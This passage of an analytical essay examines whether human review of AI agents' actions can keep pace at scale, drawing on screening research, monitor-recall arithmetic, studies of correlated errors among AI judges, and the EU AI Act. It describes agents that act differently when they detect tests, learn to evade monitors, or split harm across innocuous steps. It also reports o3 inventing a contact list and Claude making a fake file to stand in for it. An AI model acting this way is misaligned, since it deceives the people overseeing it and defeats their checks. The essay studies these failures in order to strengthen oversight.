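Most of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have worked poorly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed to remove it, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, and only one helped: short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the bursts also produced more false alarms.

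Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. In one version, they added 50 test displays with a T to 250 ordinary ones, and told the students after each test whether they had missed it. The students then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. Presenting the test displays in bursts worked about as well.

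The added displays were numerous, making up a sixth of the work and raising the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. The benefit was also narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the tests. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at shapes resembling the planted letter but did not inspect more of each display. Planted items may therefore do little to help people find kinds of threats that nobody thought to plant.

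Airports have used a similar system for years. Software adds fake weapons and bombs to about 1% to 4% of the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) found that a reasonably reliable score takes about 100 of these items per screener, or 2,500 to 10,000 bags at the usual rates. Buser concludes that the scores can validly measure how well screeners detect real threats, but also cites research in which a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, so screeners could learn to spot the fakes instead of real threats.

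Buser also led a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, although European rules normally limit them to 20 minutes. Their detection rate fell during a session only when they had to analyse many images per minute. This suggests that pace can matter more than session length, and an organisation with more and more data to review is likely to raise the pace.

Planted items seem more dependable for measuring misses than for preventing them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen, though a second reader is a demanding comparison. Evans and colleagues suggested using them to audit radiologists routinely, which would give an estimate of misses without waiting years for interval cancers to appear. Anthropic used planted dangerous commands to test software testers in much the same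 way.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

A reviewer who works with AI often sees its verdict as well as the item. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a controlled study by Dratsch and colleagues of what happens when the verdict is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers, who had simulated the product, made its first ten suggestions correct to build trust and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

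| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Human approval can be a much weaker second safeguard when the reader sees the machine's answer first. Suppose a machine gets 100 cases wrong. A reader who judged them independently and was right 80% of the time would correct 80. A reader who saw the machine's answer first would correct only 20 at the inexperienced radiologists' rate.

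Advice from a real product may do less damage than the simulated advice did. The simulated product was wrong in 30% of the later cases, no patient's health depended on the ratings, and the study compared right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice. MASAI's radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. They were supposed to read each scan before turning on the software's marks. That precaution would help in other fields too, although it uses up some of the time the machine was meant to save.

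### Whether cheaper filtering leads to more collection

If a filter reduces the resources needed to process each item, its owner may respond by collecting more. The CMS experiment did this with a method called scouting, which stores only a summary of each collision so that the detector can record many more. *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (2024) explains that limited computing power had once restricted the detailed version of this method. With more processors, CMS ran it on every collision that passed the relevant first-stage rules. In the busiest conditions, scouting recorded about 26,000 collisions a second.

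CMS also "parks" extra data beyond its normal output as a planned backlog, according to *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026). Even though scouting takes little computing, its average rate fell between 2022 and 2023 because physicists added stricter selections.

Military targeting also fits the pattern, since the United States aimed at far more targets once software could propose them faster. The NSA's watch lists grew after computers could search telegrams by content, although political demand for the names was at least as important. AI agents may be another example, because a developer who no longer has to answer every prompt can run more agents at once. Nobody has published figures that separate this effect from the agents' growing abilities.

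Machine filtering didn't cause the growth in the FBI's recordings. Their number rose quickly while people were still doing the listening, because the attacks of 2001 had changed the bureau's priorities. At STOC, papers became easier to write but may not have become easier to review. Cheaper document review could tempt lawyers to demand more documents from the other side, but courts can refuse. Screening programmes may invite more age groups because medical guidelines recommend it, though AI could make those recommendations less expensive to follow.

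Cheaper filtering seems most likely to increase data collection when one organisation controls both and benefits from having more data. The extra data can then cancel some of the filter's advantages, even if the filter works as well as before. If the amount of data doubles and nothing else changes, a filter that misses 1% of what matters will miss twice as many important items, and reviewers will have twice as many flags to read.

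## What the pattern predicts for human oversight of AI agents

A company that runs AI agents decides how much they do and how closely anyone checks them, and it usually gains when they do more. In the earlier cases, organisations in that position tended to respond to cheaper filtering by taking in more material. This suggests four predictions about companies that use agents heavily, which anyone with access to their records could test at the end of 2028:

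| Prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People see a falling share of agent actions | Actions that a person opened, divided by all actions in the logs | The share holds steady while the agents' output grows |
| People move from judging actions to setting thresholds | Hours spent on each kind of work | Most oversight hours still go to individual actions |
| Companies use the time that monitors save to run more agents | Agent actions per reviewer, before and after a company adopts a monitor | Companies keep the same number of agents and examine flagged actions for longer |
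| Companies do not count what their monitors miss unless someone requires it | Published estimates of misses | Most large companies publish such estimates voluntarily |

The safest prediction is that people will review a falling share of agents' actions, but it is also the least informative. Many actions are as trivial as opening a file, so the share could fall from 1% to 0.1% without much loss. It would be more useful to know what share of deletions, payments and messages to outsiders a person had reviewed. A rule that ties reviewing to output can also keep the share from falling, as it did for years at ICLR.

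Some people in the industry already recommend the move to thresholds. Emre Kazim, a co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, does so in SiliconANGLE's opinion article *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). He argues that people cannot supervise systems that make millions of decisions a second, so AI should monitor AI while people define the rules and thresholds. He also denies that a sampled audit is real oversight of such systems. But people who set a threshold need to know what falls below it, and a sampled audit is one of the few ways to find out.

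Running more agents can cancel the benefit of better checking. In an example from Naito, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Comparing companies that adopted monitors with similar companies that did not would separate this effect from the agents' growing abilities.

The prediction that misses will go uncounted already has exceptions. Anthropic published miss rates for the classifier that approves its coding agent's actions, and Meta publishes estimates of how many harmful posts users see. Each company chose what to measure and could stop measuring it.

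### How much a monitor finds

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000,000 actions a day, and its 40 reviewers can examine 20,000 of them. Five actions a day are harmful, such as sending customer records to an outside server. If the reviewers choose actions at random and recognise every harmful one they see, they find one about every 20 days, after about 100 have occurred.

A monitor that flags 1% of actions with 80% recall does far better. It flags 20,000 actions a day, including four of the five harmful ones, and the reviewers have just enough time to examine them all. They then have no time for a discard sample unless they take it from the flags:

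| How the company uses 20,000 reviews a day | Harmful actions that reach a reviewer | Misses that come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | One in 20 days | Does not apply |
| All flagged actions | 4 a day | None |
| 18,000 flagged actions and 2,000 discards | 3.6 a day | One in about 1,000 days |

Reviewing the discard sample here takes a lot of time away from reviewing flagged actions. For each harmful action reviewers find that the monitor missed, nearly 400 that it flagged go unread.

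Planted tests measure recall much faster. If the company adds 200 staged harmful actions to the logs and the monitor flags 160 of them, its recall for actions like those is probably between 74% and 85%. A small sample of the logs the monitor discards is still useful because it can reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to stage.

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. Only one flag in 5,000 is real, so a reviewer who examines 500 a day sees a harmful action about once in ten working days. The experiments with radiologists and baggage screeners found that people do badly at such work. If these reviewers recognised half of the harmful actions they saw, they would catch two of the five a day. If they did no better than Anthropic's software testers, who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would catch about one every two days.

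*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. It involves automation bias, fatigue and fading skills, and the report warns that it can go on unnoticed long before a failure gets through. To detect it, the report suggests tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each item, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch.

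People also disagree about which actions are harmful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This may not matter much for clear cases, such as stolen customer records, but the monitor's recall on borderline cases depends on whose labels the company uses, as it does in legal discovery.

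Suppose the company doubles the number of agents but hires no reviewers. The agents take 4,000,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor flags 40,000. The company raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 20,000 again, which reduces recall to, say, 70%. Seven harmful actions a day now reach the reviewers instead of four, but the monitor misses three instead of one. If the company counted only the harmful actions found, oversight would appear to have improved.

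### What differs from the older cases

Companies have more control over their agents than most of the earlier organisations had over their material. A company can pause its agents at short notice, whereas Facebook could not stop people from uploading the Christchurch video.

A company that runs AI agents can also keep a complete log of their actions. GCHQ deletes most of what its filters reject, so it cannot search that data when it later learns what it should have looked for. A company that keeps its logs can run a better monitor over last year's actions, as Anthropic did when it searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins. The company can also rerun an agent, whereas nobody can rerun a wiretapped conversation. If an agent deletes the wrong database, engineers can give copies of the agent the same task 100 times in a sealed environment and count how often they repeat the mistake.

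Even a complete log can be hard to understand. When several agents divide a task, the reasoning behind a decision is spread across their separate records. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can also come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step for an investigator to find. In the example, each harmful act was a single action. If the harm instead came from 30 harmless-looking actions by four agents, a reviewer who saw only one action would have no reason to object, however carefully they looked. Monitors and reviewers would need to examine whole tasks, which takes longer.

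Unlike the telegrams an agency reads, agents may recognise that someone is overseeing them. An agent that detects signs of a test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards, which would make reruns less informative. This matters less when engineers plant staged actions in a log, because they are testing the monitor and the reviewers rather than the agent, though a monitor built on a language model might also recognise staged actions.

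Reid and colleagues recommend keeping monitors' scores out of the agents' training, because agents might otherwise learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding harm. They add that a model's written reasoning does not always match what it does, but remains one of the best available sources of evidence.

Outsiders can also exploit weak oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

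### Errors that models share

Complete logs let people use one monitor to check another. Suppose two monitors each catch 80 out of 100 harmful actions. If their errors are independent, the second catches 16 of the 20 that the first missed, for a total of 96. If they tend to miss the same actions, the second might catch only 6 of those 20, for a total of 86.

Shared errors would also mislead anyone who used the second monitor to measure the first. A natural estimate of the first monitor's recall is the share of cases caught by the second that the first also caught. With independent errors, that share is 64 out of 80, or 80%, which is correct. With the shared errors, it is 74 out of 80, so the company would believe that the first monitor's recall was more than 92%.

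Two studies from 2025 suggest that models often share errors. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues), compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One comparison covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other comparison, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% at random. The pattern was similar when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs.

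Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, created a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. If they match on 91% instead, they have covered half of the distance from 82% to 100%, which gives a similarity of 0.5. (The full measure also considers which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are.)

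Goel and colleagues had nine models, without an answer key, judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, partly because similar models were often more accurate too. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family gave a small Qwen model 71% and a more capable Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

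In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Goel and colleagues worry that as models' mistakes become harder to spot, people will defer more to AI oversight, while the overseeing models increasingly share those mistakes. They acknowledge relying on multiple-choice tests and not establishing that similarity causes the judges' bias.

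Follow-up work in 2026 mostly supports them:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
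- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with a different kind of AI judge.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers had errors about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. Unlike the 2025 studies, it emphasises that more accurate judges do not necessarily have more independent errors, which is a weaker claim than that their errors are more alike.

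The panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent votes. This is the number of judges divided by 1 plus the average correlation (0.39) times the number of other judges, or 9 divided by about 4.1. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes. Adding more monitors of the same kind therefore soon stops helping.

Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong. Every good model will appear to make the same mistake on those questions, and they make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists disagreement among human raters as one possible cause of its results. The studies also used quizzes, forecasts and graded answers, so they do not show how often a monitor overlooks the same harmful actions as the agent it is watching. They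 are still a good reason to measure that overlap before relying on a second monitor.

Agents can also pass errors to one another. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3, working with agents from another company to organise an event, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

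### Limiting agents to what people can review

The most direct remedy is to cap the inflow. Naito proposes a way for institutions such as patent offices, where anyone may submit work, to do this. The institution limits how much time its reviewers spend, for example to 100 hours a week. Each verified person may make a fixed number of submissions per period. A formula estimates the burden of each submission from features a clerk could count, such as pages and claims, so nobody has to judge its quality in advance.

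Submissions beyond these limits are still possible if somebody waits in person at an office that checks identity. The basic wait might be two hours, and a submission with eight times the permitted burden would take 16 hours. Naito chose waiting over a fee because a rich company could easily pay for thousands of submissions but would still have to find a person for each wait. Naito offers the scheme only to prove that such a limit is possible, and does not recommend it as it stands because it would be hard on people who are disabled, poor or far away.

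In Naito's simulations, which used assumed rather than measured growth rates, the whole design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to get around the burden formula within about six years, and Naito thinks AI might help them do so in one or two. The limit on the number of submissions was more durable than the formula.

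A company that runs its own agents needs none of this machinery because it can start fewer of them. How much work it gives up depends on what it caps. If a person had to examine every action, the company in the example would have to cut its agents' work by 99%, which would defeat the purpose of having them. It could instead cap the number of flagged actions. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or hiring reviewers. The company would then have to stay at 2,000,000 actions a day until it hired more people or found a better monitor, and it could not quietly raise the threshold for flagging instead.

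Limiting how much agents do reduces growth rather than accuracy, so a company with fast-growing competitors will be reluctant to do it. Agents could also get around a limit on the number of actions, much as applicants fit more into each patent application when they may file fewer. An agent limited to 100 commands could put 50 commands into a script and run it as one.

### Other remedies and their costs

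The most popular proposal is to have people review only irreversible actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), among other works, recommends this. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has told US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

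Suppose one action in 1,000 in the example is hard to undo, and three of the five harmful actions are among these 2,000. Reviewers who examined only these could spend ten times as long on each, and one in about 670 would be harmful instead of one in 5,000. But they would not see the other two harmful actions, so the monitor would have to block those without human help.

The rule or classifier that picks out irreversible actions can also miss some, because an agent might reach an irreversible result through steps that each seem easy to reverse. *Agent-Native Applications* also proposes letting agents request help when they are uncertain, which is useful but does not catch an agent that is confident and wrong.

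Independent monitors take computing time to run, and the research on shared errors suggests that choosing one from a different company is not enough to make it independent. A less accurate monitor can be the better choice if it fails for different reasons. In the example of 100 harmful actions, adding a second monitor with 80% recall that shared the first one's errors raised the total caught from 80 to 86. A set of fixed rules that caught only half of all harmful actions would raise it to 90 if its errors were independent of the first monitor's. Fixed rules, spending limits and formal verification do not depend on a language model's judgment, though people can still write a bad rule.

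Outside audits address the prediction that companies will not count what their own monitors miss. An auditor could plant tests that the company has never seen, run a different monitor over the stored logs, and publish the results. The audit would come too late to stop a harmful action, and the company would have to show confidential records to outsiders. Auditors are also hard to find. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments are struggling to provide.

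For the company in the example, the best combination is probably a cap on flagged actions, human approval for the few irreversible ones, and an outside auditor who tests the monitor and the reviewers. A second monitor is worth adding if tests show it catches what the first one misses.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

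These duties do not apply yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The law's preamble says that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made it harder than expected for companies to comply.

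Many agents will fall outside the rules even then. The European Commission lists education, employment, critical infrastructure and border control among the high-risk areas, so an agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered and an ordinary coding agent would not. The boundary is unclear, and Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

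Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it leaves room for a monitor that selects what people see. But the oversight must be effective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a sensible test: a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome, and without these, approval becomes "largely formal". A provider whose agent produces approval requests faster than anyone could read them would have trouble arguing that its design allows effective oversight.

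A company that uses an agent may be able to comply more easily than the agent's provider. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the act obliges providers to design oversight measures but does not clearly oblige their customers to carry them out. Customers must assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise. On this reading, a company could arguably comply while giving a well-trained employee 10,000 approvals a day, even if the employee examined almost none of them.

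Nominal review would therefore defeat the purpose of Article 14, but might not always break the law. No court has had to decide this yet because the duties have not taken effect. Providers could partly fix the problem by stating in their instructions how many actions one person can review in a day, since customers have to follow those instructions.

Regulators would still need a way to tell nominal review from real review. Reid and colleagues suggest planting failures in reviewers' normal work, then comparing what they catch with what people catch when they have enough time. Article 14 does not require such a test or set a minimum score. The technical standards could do so. Gardhouse and colleagues expected them by the end of 2026, but note that the standard for accuracy describes how to measure it without saying how accurate a system must be.
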